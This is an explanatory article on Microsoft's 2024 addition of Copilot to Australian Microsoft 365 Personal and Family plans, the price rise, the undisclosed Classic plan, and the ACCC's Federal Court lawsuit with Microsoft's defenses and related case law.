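# Microsoft's apology and refunds over the Copilot price rise in Microsoft 365

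## The Copilot price rise and what subscribers were told

Microsoft 365 Personal and Microsoft 365 Family are household subscriptions to Word, Excel and the other Office programs, with online storage. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot, its generative AI assistant, to both subscriptions in Australia and raised their prices. Subscribers could keep their old features at the old price by moving to a plan without Copilot, called Classic, but Microsoft did not mention that plan in its notices about the change. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Microsoft over those notices on 27 October 2025. On 6 November, Microsoft apologized to its Australian subscribers and offered refunds to those who moved to Classic. The lawsuit continued, and in 2026 authorities in Italy and the United Kingdom opened their own investigations.

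### The subscriptions and what Copilot added

Microsoft has sold Office to households by subscription since 2013, originally as Office 365. The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), the regulator's outline of its Federal Court case, lists what customers were buying before the change. A Personal subscriber had Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote, cloud storage, the Defender security application, email without advertisements, and extra effects in the video editor Clipchamp. A Family subscriber had all of this and could share it with up to five other people. Each person had one terabyte of storage, for a total of six on a full Family plan. According to Engadget's *This Microsoft 365 Family plan cloud storage change may leave you frustrated*, Microsoft has since cut this to two terabytes shared by the whole household, for new subscribers from 8 October 2026 and for existing ones from their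 first renewal on or after 2 May 2027. Neither the price rise nor the court case concerns business subscriptions, which are separate products.

Microsoft launched Copilot in 2023, and since January 2024 had sold households a separate subscription, Copilot Pro, that put the assistant inside the Office programs. In October 2024 it began including Copilot in Personal and Family, whether or not subscribers wanted it. Copilot drafts and rewrites text in Word, writes formulas and analyzes data in Excel, produces outlines and slides in PowerPoint, and drafts emails and summarizes long threads in Outlook. Microsoft also added Designer, a program for making and editing images.

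In early 2025 Microsoft limited each subscription to 60 "AI credits" a month, enough for about two requests a day. It deducted one credit whenever the user asked for something specific, such as a passage of text, a table or an image. AI features in Paint, Photos and Notepad used the same credits. Heavy users could pay extra for Copilot Pro. In a Family plan only the subscription owner could use Copilot, so other members did not get the feature that came with the higher price. By October 2026 Microsoft had moved to a mix of credits and caps on particular features, and its plan comparison describes the caps in words ("standard usage", "extensive usage") instead of numbers.

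### Prices, renewal and the worldwide rollout

The Australian prices, including tax, changed as follows.

| Plan | Billing | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Yearly | A$109 | A$159 | A$50 |
| Personal | Monthly | A$11 | A$16 | A$5 |
| Family | Yearly | A$139 | A$179 | A$40 |
| Family | Monthly | A$14 | A$18 | A$4 |

According to the ACCC, the price of the yearly plans rose by 45 per cent for Personal and 29 per cent for Family. In dollar terms, the increase over a year was slightly larger for people who paid by the month, at A$60 for Personal and A$48 for Family.

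Microsoft said the new prices reflected what it had added over the past decade and would pay for future work, so it did not present the increase purely as a charge for Copilot. According to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a law firm's account of the company's defense, Microsoft has also told the court that these were the first increases since it introduced the two products in Australia, apart from adjustments for exchange rates. But *Australian prices of Microsoft 365 up by over 30%*, from Office Watch, a news site for Office users, counts this as the third Australian rise, after one of 11 per cent in 2017 and a later one of A$10. The two versions agree only if both earlier rises were adjustments for exchange rates.

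Under auto-renewal, which Microsoft calls "recurring billing", Microsoft renews a subscription and charges the customer's card unless the customer cancels. Existing subscribers paid the new price from their next renewal, and Microsoft promises to email subscribers at least 30 days before that date. Since the first emails went out on 31 October 2024, the first higher charges would have fallen around the end of November. Someone who had renewed for a year in late October 2024 kept the old price until the following October. Subscribers who did nothing would eventually pay more, and for most of them, Microsoft's messages were the only prompt to act.

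Australia was one of six test markets, along with New Zealand, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. On 16 January 2025 Microsoft extended the change to most of the world and described the October launch as a pilot (Microsoft, 2025). Most of its 84 million household subscribers now received Copilot, and prices rose by amounts that varied by country. Microsoft also began adding a setting to turn Copilot off, starting with Word. The setting hid the assistant but did not move subscribers to a cheaper plan. Microsoft mentioned the Classic plans in the same announcement, and it now relies on that mention in court.

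### The three messages to Australian subscribers

Microsoft first told subscribers about the price rise in a post on its Asia-Pacific news site on 31 October 2024, titled *Unlock your potential with Copilot and Designer in Microsoft 365 Personal and Family*. Most of the post described what Copilot could do in each program. In a few sentences on the price, Microsoft said that it was going up, that existing subscribers would pay the new amount at their next renewal, and that the increase varied by market, and it referred readers to its website for details. The post did not state the increase for Australia. Microsoft directed people who expected to use Copilot heavily to the more expensive Copilot Pro, but named no plan for people who did not want Copilot. When the ACCC sued, Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, reported that Microsoft had deleted the post.

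The first email went to far more people, about 2.7 million Australians who had auto-renewal switched on. The lawsuit's figure of 2.7 million comes from this mailing. Microsoft sent the email between 31 October 2024 and 31 January 2025, at least 30 days before each subscriber's renewal date. Under the heading "Upcoming price change for your Microsoft 365 subscription", Microsoft said it was adjusting prices to keep improving the subscription and to give customers early access to AI features. It would charge the new price unless the subscriber cancelled or turned off recurring billing. Microsoft also invited readers to learn how to manage their subscription, "including how to cancel".

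The email told subscribers that by continuing they would "maintain access" to their cloud storage, their security software, "AI-powered features" and their other benefits. Subscribers already had the storage and security software, and presumably wanted to keep them. The AI features were new, and Microsoft was willing to sell the subscription without them at the old price. Because the email listed all of these together, readers had little reason to suspect that they could decline the AI features and keep the rest.

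Microsoft began sending the second email in mid-November 2024, seven days before each renewal. The heading, "Important update about your Microsoft 365 [Personal/Family] subscription", did not mention price, but in the text Microsoft gave the amount and date of the payment and said it would take the payment unless the subscriber cancelled. It added that subscribers could cancel at any time, or change how they paid, through their Microsoft account. The passage the ACCC quotes does not mention Copilot.

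None of the three messages mentioned Classic. According to Maddocks, Microsoft admits this but argues that the lines about managing and cancelling a subscription gave customers enough notice that they had options. The ACCC adds that the web pages where Microsoft sold the two subscriptions listed only the more expensive plans. Microsoft began to mention Classic elsewhere on its website in January 2025, but the ACCC's example of the second email, from April of that year, still does not mention it.

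### The cancellation flow

To find the Classic plan, subscribers had to start cancelling their existing subscription. In the subscriptions section of their Microsoft account, they selected "Manage" and then "Cancel subscription". The next page showed other plans they could switch to, including Classic. Microsoft explained on its support page that after a customer confirmed the switch, the old subscription usually ran until its renewal date, when the new plan and price took effect.

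The ACCC describes the Classic screen in one place as the page after "Cancel subscription" and in another as a page "late in the cancellation process". The first description suggests that the number of clicks was not much of an obstacle. The greater difficulty was that people who wanted to keep Word and several years of stored files had to press "Cancel subscription" without having heard that doing so would lead to the Classic option. ACCC chair Gina Cass-Gottlieb made a similar point when she announced the case, saying that the Office programs are essential to many people and have few substitutes, so cancelling is a decision that many "would not make lightly".

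The ACCC published an example subscriber's timeline to show how the messages related to the renewal date. The subscriber buys a year of Microsoft 365 Personal for A$109 on 19 April 2024 and leaves auto-renewal on. The blog post appears on 31 October. On 9 January 2025, a hundred days before the renewal date, Microsoft sends the first email, announcing that it is adding AI features to the plan and that the price will be A$159 from 19 April. Microsoft sends the second email on 13 April, asking anyone who wants to avoid the charge to cancel two days before the renewal date, which leaves about four days to act. The subscriber does nothing, and Microsoft renews the plan for A$159 on 19 April.

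At any time between January and mid-April, the subscriber in the ACCC's example could have opened the cancellation flow, chosen Classic and paid A$109 again, but did not know this. The subscriber instead paid A$50 more for the year and received Copilot. Whether that was a loss depends on whether the subscriber would have chosen Copilot at that price, and the same applies to each of the 2.7 million subscribers.

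### What the Classic plan offered, and to whom

Classic was nearly the same as the old subscription, under a new name. It kept the Office programs, one terabyte of storage per person, the Defender security software, ad-free email, the Clipchamp effects and technical support, all at the previous price, but lacked Copilot and the monthly AI credits. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Classic Explained* points out that the software on the customer's computer was the same for both plans, and the license determined which features appeared.

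The plans were likely to differ more over time. Microsoft (2025) promised Classic subscribers regular security updates in its November 2025 email but warned that they might not receive new features. In court, the company calls Classic a static product that it will eventually discontinue. This matters to the dispute over whether Classic was the customer's existing plan without Copilot, as the ACCC maintains, or a lesser one. The practical difference was small for a subscriber deciding in early 2025, when Office Watch described the two plans as the same for the time being, apart from Copilot.

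Classic was the only option that let a household avoid Copilot and otherwise carry on as before. Microsoft's other products without Copilot involved giving up much more. Microsoft 365 Basic is a cheaper subscription with a tenth of the storage and no installed desktop programs. Office 2024 is a one-time purchase for a single computer, without cloud storage or later upgrades.

The cheaper plan, Classic, was not open to everyone. Microsoft offered it to existing subscribers who had recurring billing switched on, and they had to keep recurring billing on to stay in the plan. People who had subscribed through Apple, Google or a shop could switch only if that seller allowed a change of plan. Guidance for new customers conflicted. Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer organization, said they could get Classic too, while Office Watch said they could not. Existing subscribers also faced a limit that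 Microsoft had not explained well. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft Faces Legal Action in Australia*, the company reserved Classic for people who had not yet renewed at the higher price. If so, many people who found out about Classic because they noticed the larger charge on their card could no longer switch to it.

Microsoft said in January 2025 only that the offer of Classic was "for a limited time". When the ACCC announced its case that October, it advised that subscribers who had not renewed since 8 July 2025 might still find Classic by starting to cancel, and it cautioned that Microsoft could change the terms at any time. Office Watch could not explain the July date because, as far as it knew, Microsoft had offered Classic since the price rise. Office Watch's *Last Chance* later quoted a note from Microsoft's documentation that subscribers in Australia and New Zealand could not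 switch to Classic after 31 December 2025, which was also the deadline for the Australian refund.

In Australia, the Classic plan has been closed to newcomers for almost a year. Its status elsewhere in late 2026 is unclear. In April 2026 Microsoft was still describing Classic as a limited option for some existing subscribers, usually during cancellation. Microsoft's current page about changing plans still directs people who want fewer features to "Cancel subscription", but it names Classic only as a plan to upgrade from. In *Opting Out of Microsoft 365's Copilot AI*, the US software blogger Tsai (2025) described cancelling his US$69.99 plan in January 2025 and seeing only more expensive ones. After more than an hour of online chat, a support agent told him that he could not move to Classic until his renewal date. In later additions to the post, he reported that Classic was not on offer as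 renewal approached in October 2026, or in November when he took out a new subscription and began to cancel it. Microsoft instead offered him two free months of the plan with Copilot. Billing errors complicated his case, so it does not show what other Americans would see.

Even customers who got onto Classic may not stay on it. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Classic* relays reports that Microsoft had renewed some Classic subscriptions as the more expensive plan, but gives no count.

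### How customers found the plan

News of Classic spread mainly from customer to customer. Information Age's *Aussies push back against Microsoft 365 price hikes* recounts that an Australian subscriber posted the price-rise email on Reddit in January 2025 and drew hundreds of replies. Another user soon wrote that they had "found a work around". When they tried to cancel, Microsoft's website offered to return them to a "Classic" subscription at the lower price. Many others then reported that this worked for them. A few could not find the option, possibly because they had subscribed through another company. Much of the anger was less about the price than about Microsoft's failure to mention the Classic plan. One user wrote that the plan should have been in the email, and another that it ought to be illegal to move everybody to a more expensive subscription while a cheaper one existed.

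When journalists asked, Microsoft confirmed that the plan existed. It told Information Age that existing subscribers could switch to Classic for a limited time, and a representative told Stevivor, an Australian games and technology site, that subscribers in Australia could go back to Classic. Consumer NZ published instructions for finding the plan, which Tsai passed on to his readers. One replied that he had "no clue" about the change and had now switched. Another had not seen Classic when she went to manage her plan, and found it only when she tried to turn off recurring billing.

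These accounts show that the plan was real and that ordinary customers could miss it. They are a poor guide to how many of the 2.7 million would have taken it, because people who are content with a price rise or have not noticed it do not usually write about it on Reddit. The advice also did not reach everyone, and in October 2025, about nine months after the Reddit thread, Office Watch was still receiving complaints from people who had renewed at the higher price and had not learned of the cheaper plan from Microsoft's emails.

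The regulator, the ACCC, says it drew on a significant number of consumer reports, and on commentary in forums such as Reddit, when it set up its investigation. It calls the information it received through its Infocentre, which takes reports from the public, "critical" in alerting it to the conduct, and especially in showing that the Classic plan was available in the cancellation flow.

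## The Australian lawsuit and Microsoft's defense

The ACCC sued Microsoft Corporation and its Australian subsidiary, Microsoft Pty Ltd, in the Federal Court of Australia. The American parent prepared the messages about the price rise, and the subsidiary sells the subscriptions to Australian customers. On the day of the filing, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was reviewing the claim in detail and would work constructively with the regulator, according to Information Age's *Microsoft 365 price hikes misled Australians, ACCC says*. Microsoft apologized to subscribers ten days later but went on to contest the lawsuit. By July 2026 it had filed a defense, which Maddocks summarized and quoted that month.

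The case's file number is NSD1977/2025, according to *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor*, a law firm's note by Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung. They expect the outcome to matter to other technology companies, many of which now earn money from AI by adding it to existing subscriptions.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. According to Maddocks, Microsoft admits, or at least does not dispute, that it raised the prices, that it published the blog post and sent the two emails with the wording the ACCC alleges, and that it did not mention the Classic plan in any of them. They disagree about what an ordinary subscriber would have understood from those messages, and about whether Microsoft had to mention Classic.

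### The three alleged representations

The ACCC alleges that Microsoft made three false representations to subscribers who had auto-renewal switched on. In law, a representation is a claim that a business states or implies to customers.

| What Microsoft allegedly conveyed | Messages the ACCC relies on | Provisions of the Australian Consumer Law |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers had to accept Copilot to keep their subscription | Blog post, first email | Sections 18 and 29(1)(l) |
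| Subscribers had to pay a higher price to keep their subscription | Blog post, first email, second email | Sections 18 and 29(1)(i) |
| Subscribers had only two choices: accept Copilot at the higher price, or cancel | First email, second email | Sections 18 and 29(1)(i), (l) and (m) |

The ACCC calls all of these claims false because a subscriber could have moved to Classic, paid the old price and done without Copilot. The messages differ from row to row because each covered different things. The blog post did not discuss cancelling, which is presumably why the ACCC does not rely on it for the claim that subscribers had two choices, to accept Copilot or cancel. The second email was about the coming payment, so on its own it is weak evidence that Microsoft conveyed those two choices. The ACCC allows for this by pleading that Microsoft conveyed them in the first email, the second, or both.

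Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law is a general ban on conduct in trade or commerce that misleads or deceives people, or is likely to do so. Section 29 bans false or misleading claims about a list of particular subjects when a business supplies or promotes something. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's guide *Australian Consumer Law* explains that section 29 applies in addition to section 18, so one email can breach both. The ACCC has a practical reason to plead both, since a court can impose a financial penalty for a breach of section 29 but not for a breach of section 18.

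Paragraph (i) of section 29(1) covers claims about price, and the allegation that subscribers had to pay more fits it easily. One of the other two paragraphs, (l), covers claims about "the need for any goods or services", according to Dundas Lawyers' *False and misleading representations*. The usual example would be a mechanic who tells a driver that sound brakes need replacing. The ACCC applies the paragraph to a bundle, alleging that Microsoft told people they needed to take Copilot to keep Word and their stored files.

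Paragraph (m) covers the existence, exclusion or effect of a condition, warranty, guarantee, right or remedy. The ACCC has used it against companies accused of misdescribing customers' legal rights over faulty goods, as in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v LG Electronics Australia Pty Ltd* (2018), where the Federal Court of Australia allowed its appeal in part. Here the ACCC refers to a "condition or right", and the right would be to stay on the old terms. A court might hesitate to call that a right, because Microsoft could withdraw Classic whenever it liked. The ACCC could still win on price if it lost on paragraph (m).

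According to the ACCC, Microsoft made all three claims partly by telling subscribers that it would charge the new price unless they cancelled, and partly by not mentioning Classic. The ACCC adds that subscribers reasonably expected to hear about Classic because Microsoft was writing to them about how to keep their subscriptions.

Much of the ACCC's case depends on what Microsoft left out. In the passages the ACCC quotes, Microsoft told subscribers what would happen if they did nothing and how they could prevent it, but it never wrote that these were their only two choices. Microsoft can fairly argue that a renewal notice does not have to list every plan it sells.

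### How Australian courts judge silence and overall impressions

Australian law does not require a seller to tell customers everything that might help them. But CBOS, Tasmania's consumer agency, says in *False and misleading conduct explained* that a business can break the law by leaving out relevant facts, and can mislead people without intending to. Gilbert + Tobin add that a literally true statement is misleading if it also conveys a second meaning that is false. This matters here because Microsoft was in fact going to charge the new price to anyone who did not act.

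The leading case on silence is *Demagogue v Ramensky*, which the Full Federal Court decided in 1992. The buyers had agreed to purchase an apartment in Queensland before it was built. The seller did not tell them that the owners would need a licence for the driveway because it would cross public land. The court let the buyers out of the contract. It held that silence can mislead when the circumstances would lead a person to expect the other side to disclose such a fact if it existed.

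The condition in that test, "if such a fact existed", is important to the Microsoft case because few subscribers would have guessed that Microsoft was still willing to sell them the old plan. The court does not need to find that they guessed it, only that people reading about a 45 per cent price rise would have expected Microsoft to mention a way of avoiding it if there was one.

Microsoft can point to limits on this principle. In *Miller v BMW Australia Finance* (2010), a finance company lent a business the money for an insurance premium, and the insurance broker did not mention that the policy could not be cancelled. The High Court, Australia's highest court, found for the broker, holding that the law on misleading conduct did not oblige one party to a commercial negotiation to volunteer information merely because it would help the other. However, the lender was a professional that could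 have asked, and a household with an Office subscription is in a weaker position.

*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Medibank Private Limited* (2018), which the ACCC lost in the Federal Court of Australia, is closer on its facts. Medibank, a health insurer, had decided to limit what it paid for pathology and radiology in hospital. The ACCC alleged that it failed to notify existing members despite having represented that it would. A judge dismissed the case in 2017, and Maddocks reported at the time that this was largely because the evidence did not support key parts of it. The ACCC appealed, arguing that the judge had overlooked the dominant message of Medibank's communications, and lost again. The Full Court thought Medibank had treated its members harshly and unfairly, but did not find that this amounted to unconscionable conduct. That is a separate and more serious allegation,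 which the ACCC has not made against Microsoft.

Medibank shows that a company can leave its customers uninformed, and treat them unfairly, without breaking this law. The regulator still has to prove that the company conveyed something false. In that case, the evidence did not establish that Medibank had led members to believe they would receive notice. In the Microsoft case, the regulator starts with three messages whose wording nobody disputes.

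The phrase "dominant message" comes from a 2013 High Court case that the ACCC won against TPG, an internet provider. TPG had advertised unlimited broadband for A$29.99 a month in large type. In much smaller type, it added that customers had to rent a home phone line from it for another A$30 a month. The Full Federal Court had excused most of the advertisements, partly because people knew that companies often sold broadband and phone lines together. A majority of the High Court disagreed, reasoning that many people take in only the general thrust of an advertisement and that TPG had chosen which words to emphasize. The majority also held that a company can break the law by drawing people in with a false impression, even if they learn the truth before they buy.

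Unlike viewers of a television advertisement, subscribers who receive an email about their own bill have a reason to read it closely and can go back to it. But close reading would not have helped a Microsoft subscriber discover Classic, whereas a TPG customer could have found the phone line in the small print.

Two supermarket cases from 2026 show the Federal Court applying sections 18 and 29 to prices. Coles had briefly raised the prices of common products, then put them on its "Down Down" promotion at or above their earlier regular prices. According to Mondaq's *When “Down Down” Wasn’t Really Down*, the court found in May that 13 of the 14 price tickets it examined were misleading. In a later ruling on Woolworths, it found all 12 sample tickets misleading. Justice Michael O'Bryan decided both cases. In reasoning quoted in ChannelNews' *Woolworths Misled Shoppers With “Prices Dropped” Discounts,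 Court Rules*, he said that an ordinary consumer who knew how briefly Woolworths had charged the higher price would not have thought the discount genuine.

If a court asked the same question about Microsoft's emails, the ACCC would have the stronger argument. A subscriber who learned that Classic was available at A$109 would no longer believe that keeping Word meant paying A$159. The comparison is limited because the supermarkets had printed an affirmative claim, a "was" price, on every ticket. The ACCC must first persuade the court that Microsoft's emails conveyed any claim about subscribers' options.

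### The argument that subscriptions are meant to change

Microsoft's broadest argument is that Copilot was the latest of many additions to a product that subscribers already understood would change. In its defense, as Maddocks quotes it, the company describes the delivery of new features as "the essence of a subscription software model". It denies that Copilot is a separate "AI product" that it inserted into a bundle, and calls it "an umbrella brand for generative AI apps and features" that continue to develop.

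Microsoft had given this explanation before the lawsuit. Its blog post of October 2024 said that it had steadily added features since 2013, such as the Defender security software and the Clipchamp video editor, and that Copilot built on "that decade of innovation". Customers would not expect a software company to offer a version without each new feature. If subscribers pay for a product that keeps changing, Microsoft can argue that a fair notice of a price rise needs to give the new price, the date and a way to cancel, and that its emails gave all three.

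The ACCC objects to what Microsoft told people about their choices. It has not alleged that Microsoft needed permission to add Copilot, or that the new price was too high. As Maddocks also argues, Microsoft's defense helps to explain why it added Copilot but does not answer the complaint about the omission. Coles had the same problem when it defended its price rises by pointing to higher supplier costs. According to Mondaq, the court was mainly concerned with the impression the tickets gave shoppers, not the reasons for the increases.

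Microsoft's sales practices also suggest that Copilot could be separated from the rest of Microsoft 365. The company sold the assistant separately, as Copilot Pro, before adding it to the subscriptions, and later created a plan without it.

The argument has some force regarding subscribers' expectations. The more subscribers see Microsoft 365 as one constantly changing product, the less reason they have to suppose that an older version is still on sale. But this can hurt Microsoft as much as it helps, because subscribers who assume the old version is gone will believe, after an email that does not mention it, that they can avoid the higher price only by cancelling. In the TPG case, the company likewise relied on what customers already knew about its industry, and the High Court did not think that this knowledge stopped the advertisements from being misleading.

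### The argument that Classic was a retention offer

Microsoft treats Classic as a retention offer, a special deal that many businesses keep for customers who are about to leave. Such an offer works only if the business does not announce it to everyone, because otherwise every customer would ask for it. According to Maddocks, Microsoft describes Classic as a time-limited legacy product for subscribers who had already started to cancel, and argues that the cancellation flow was therefore the proper place to show it. Microsoft also says that Classic was a "static offering" that would receive no further AI-related updates and would eventually be discontinued, so moving to it was a downgrade.

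This is probably Microsoft's most important argument. If the court accepted the ACCC's case without qualification, other companies would reasonably ask whether they must mention every discount for departing customers whenever they announce a price rise. Maddocks expects many subscription businesses to watch this part of the case closely.

Some of what Microsoft published before the lawsuit supports its description. By 18 January 2025, Microsoft was telling Australian customers on a page of answers that they could "downgrade" to Classic. In its worldwide announcement that month, Microsoft called the Classic plans "new". It said it would maintain them as they were, but subscribers would need the more expensive plan for certain future features.

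Other parts of the same announcement are harder to reconcile with a retention offer. Microsoft introduced the Classic plans by saying that its customers had "a variety of needs and budgets" and that it was committed to giving them options. It listed Classic beside Microsoft 365 Basic, a plan on general sale, and said that existing subscribers with recurring billing could switch to either. It did not say they had to be thinking of leaving. A company would not normally announce a retention discount on its blog as a choice for people on different budgets.

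Classic was also unusual for a retention offer because it gave customers no discount. A phone company that wants to keep a departing customer typically cuts the price below what that customer has been paying. Microsoft let subscribers keep the same programs and storage at the price they already paid, so all they gained was avoiding the change that the emails had announced.

Part of the dispute is about what "their subscription" means. If it means the product named Microsoft 365 Personal, which has included Copilot since 31 October 2024 and costs more, then subscribers did have to accept Copilot and the higher price to keep it, and Classic was a different and lesser product. If it means the programs, storage and security software that customers had been using, then they could keep all of it at the old price, and the alleged claims were false. The ACCC used the second meaning in its case, defining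 the subscriptions by what they contained before 31 October 2024.

An ordinary reader seems likely to side with the ACCC on this. In its first email, Microsoft described what subscribers would "maintain access" to as a set of benefits, beginning with cloud storage and security. Recipients would have been thinking more of their files and Word than of the name of a plan. The allegation about two choices does not depend on the definition, because even if Classic was a lesser product, it was another option for someone who wanted neither to pay more nor to cancel.

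Classic was the only option that let a household carry on as before, which is a better reason for singling it out than its price alone. That reason applies even though Microsoft could argue that there were always more than three options, since a subscriber could also move to Basic or buy Office 2024 outright, and that no email could cover them all.

It is also unclear when Microsoft first offered Classic. The ACCC alleges that the plan was available throughout the period from 31 October 2024. Australian subscribers were reporting it on Reddit in January 2025, and Microsoft described it as new that month. If Microsoft introduced Classic some weeks after the price rise, the messages it sent before then would have been accurate about the choices available. Maddocks does not list the start date among the disputed points, so Microsoft may accept the ACCC's dates. If it does not, the ACCC will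 need evidence of what the cancellation screens showed in November and December 2024.

Maddocks doubts the retention argument will defeat the case. The firm thinks Classic's temporary nature may affect the court's orders, but is unlikely to excuse Microsoft if subscribers could reasonably have expected to hear about a materially cheaper way to avoid the change.

### The argument that the emails pointed to other options

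Microsoft also relies on the lines in the two emails about managing and cancelling a subscription. According to Maddocks, the company asks the court to read both emails in full and says they gave subscribers notice that they had options.

The strongest version of Microsoft's defense is that subscribers had little left to do to find the Classic plan. The emails directed them to their account, where Classic appeared shortly after they clicked "Cancel subscription". A court judges a message by its effect on a reasonable person, and it might expect a reasonable person who objects to a price rise to look at the account page before paying.

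The wording supports Microsoft's defense less than this suggests. "Change how you pay", in the second email, most naturally refers to using a new card or a different payment method. "Manage your subscription" could include changing plans, but Microsoft's only example was cancelling, which the ACCC says was one of the two choices subscribers already thought they had. Subscribers who wanted to keep Word had no reason to follow that instruction.

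The TPG case is a problem for Microsoft on this point too. TPG had printed the extra charge in its advertisement, though in small type, and the High Court still found the advertisement misleading. Microsoft's emails did not mention Classic at all. A court that accepted a general reference to account management would be holding Microsoft to a lower standard than the High Court applied to TPG.

Maddocks says a message like this may be a "misleading half-truth" because it sets out some choices but leaves out an important cheaper one. The firm thinks the court could readily find that many ordinary consumers would assume every available plan came with the upgrade and the price rise. That seems right for the first email, in which Microsoft announced the change and explained how to avoid it. The second email is closer to a simple payment reminder, so Microsoft has a better chance of persuading the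 court that it did not need to describe other plans.

### The January 2025 posts

Microsoft's remaining argument on disclosure is that it told the public about Classic in January 2025. It cites its 16 January blog post announcing Copilot's extension to most of the world, and a support article from about the same time. In the post, Microsoft wrote that existing subscribers could switch to plans without Copilot, such as Basic, "or, for a limited time, to new Personal Classic or Family Classic plans".

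The wording is clear, and the trade press also covered the announcement. Thurrott's *Microsoft 365 Personal and Family Plans Get New Copilot Features* stated in its opening paragraph that existing subscribers would be able to move to cheaper Classic plans without AI. An Australian whose subscription renewed in August 2025, for example, had about seven months to come across this information.

The posts also show a weakness in how the ACCC framed its case. The ACCC pleads that, at all times since 31 October 2024, Microsoft made Classic visible to these subscribers only after they had begun to cancel. If this refers to where they could select the plan, it agrees with Microsoft's support article, which directs them to "Cancel subscription". But from 16 January 2025 they could read about Classic without starting to cancel, so the claim is wrong if it covers that too. The ACCC worded its press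 release more carefully, saying that beginning to cancel was the only way to "access" the plans.

Even so, the posts came too late for some subscribers and were unlikely to reach most of the rest. Those who renewed in December 2024 or early January 2025 had already paid the new price. Microsoft addressed the announcement to customers worldwide, gave the price increase in US dollars, and mentioned Classic only near the end, after suggestions for using Copilot and Designer. Australians had been through the same change eleven weeks earlier and had little reason to read about it again. Subscribers who had received an email about their own bill did not necessarily read Microsoft's blog.

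Microsoft's later conduct is harder for it to explain. It continued to send first emails until 31 January, and the second email in the ACCC's example dates from April. Microsoft had described Classic publicly in January, so the plan was no longer secret, and one more sentence in the email would have told each subscriber about it before the charge. It is difficult to see why Microsoft was still telling subscribers about Classic only in the cancellation flow in April.

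Under the TPG decision, a company can break the law at the moment it creates a false impression, even if customers later learn the truth. Maddocks similarly argues that the January posts, and the setting for turning Copilot off that arrived at the same time, "will not necessarily erase" the dominant message of the earlier renewal notices. The posts could still matter when the court considers how many people lost money and how blameworthy Microsoft was.

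### Whether the Australian subsidiary is liable

The ACCC alleges that Microsoft Pty Ltd "adopted" the messages as the company that sells the subscriptions in Australia, not that it wrote any of them. Microsoft answers that the Australian subsidiary is only a reseller. According to Maddocks, the defense is that the parent company was responsible for the relevant conduct and that the subsidiary should not be liable.

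Australian courts distinguish between making a claim and passing one on. In *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty* (2004), a small real estate agency had given buyers a brochure with a survey diagram that showed a swimming pool in the wrong place relative to the boundary. The High Court held by a majority that the agency had only passed on information supplied by others and had not itself misled the buyers. In *Google Inc v ACCC* (2013), the court ruled similarly on advertisements in Google's search results, because users would have understood that the claims came from the advertisers, and Google had not adopted them. A later Federal Court judgment on misleading conduct lists both decisions among its authorities.

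Those cases give the subsidiary a respectable argument. In its concise statement, the ACCC relies on Microsoft Pty Ltd's position as the seller and does not describe anything the company did with the messages, such as forwarding them or repeating them to customers. The court may decide that being the seller is not enough.

But the facts also differ from those in Butcher and Google, where the public could see that the information came from an unrelated source. A subscriber who received a Microsoft email about a Microsoft product would not have thought about which Microsoft company was writing. The subsidiary also sold the subscriptions that the emails were about, and stood to gain from renewals at the higher price. The court could treat the emails as coming from both companies.

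This may be Microsoft's argument most likely to succeed, but it would achieve the least because it would remove only one of the two respondents. The case would continue against the parent company, which the ACCC accuses of writing the messages.

### Whether Microsoft left out Classic on purpose

The ACCC alleges that the messages were misleading. It also alleges that Microsoft Corporation deliberately hid Classic in the cancellation flow so that fewer people would choose it and more would take Copilot, "which Microsoft US knew many consumers were sceptical of". It makes this second allegation only against the parent company.

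The ACCC can win without proving that Microsoft meant to mislead anyone, because a business can breach sections 18 and 29 unintentionally. Intent matters mainly to the size of a penalty. It could also affect the rest of the case, since a company that expected many subscribers to choose Classic if they knew about it would struggle to argue that the plan was too minor to mention.

In its published outline, the ACCC cites no evidence of what Microsoft knew or intended. That is normal at the start of a case, and the regulator has said it carried out a detailed investigation. It would ordinarily try to prove such an allegation with internal documents, like discussions of where to show Classic or forecasts of how many people would choose it. Without them, the court would have to infer a motive from the design of the screens and emails.

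Under the retention argument, Microsoft had an innocent reason to put Classic in the cancellation flow, because that is where companies put such offers. Microsoft has also given a different account of demand for Copilot, saying in its January 2025 announcement that it had learned from Copilot Pro that access to the assistant inside the Office programs was "a top reason for subscribing". But that finding came from early adopters who had chosen to pay for AI, so it is weak evidence of demand among other household subscribers.

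The January posts help Microsoft more on this allegation than on any other, because a company determined to conceal a plan would be unlikely to describe it on its own blog. But they do not explain why Microsoft left Classic out of all three of its messages in the first eleven weeks, or why its later emails still did not mention the plan. The public evidence fits a deliberate commercial choice to show Classic only to people who were ready to leave. Nothing published so far settles whether those who made that choice also knew that the emails would give a false impression.

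### A possible gap in the law

The ACCC bases its case on the three messages, not on the design of the cancellation screens. It mentions that Microsoft's sales pages listed only the more expensive plans, but it does not allege that those pages made any of the three false claims. This focus is sensible because Australian law had no specific ban on what regulators call "dark patterns", screens and menus designed to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Maddocks' *Hidden Choices* (2025) called the lawsuit a test case for that reason. The ACCC had argued in recent years that existing law did not cover dark patterns and that Australia needed a new ban on unfair practices.

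If the regulator believes that the law has a gap, Microsoft could argue that existing law doesn't prohibit hiding a plan behind a cancellation button. The ACCC would reply that an email giving a false impression has always been unlawful, regardless of how the screens that follow it are designed.

In its contribution to the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), Australia acknowledged that the ACCC had found it difficult to prove cases about manipulative design because its evidence of consumer harm was unlike what courts have traditionally accepted. The same document uses the Microsoft case as an example of how misinforming consumers can also affect competition. Generative AI is a fast-growing market with many suppliers, and people who accept one company's assistant because they think they must may be less likely to choose a rival's.

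By July 2026, after seeing the defense, the law firm Maddocks had become more confident in the ACCC's case. It called the allegation of misleading silence "orthodox and well-supported" and thought Microsoft would have a "difficult task" persuading the court that it did not need to tell customers about Classic. Maddocks formed this view before either side had presented evidence at trial. The opinion is convincing on the first email, in which Microsoft explained how to avoid the new price but left out the option that would have suited many recipients best. The allegations based on the second email, paragraph (m) and the subsidiary's role are weaker.

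### The state of the case in December 2026

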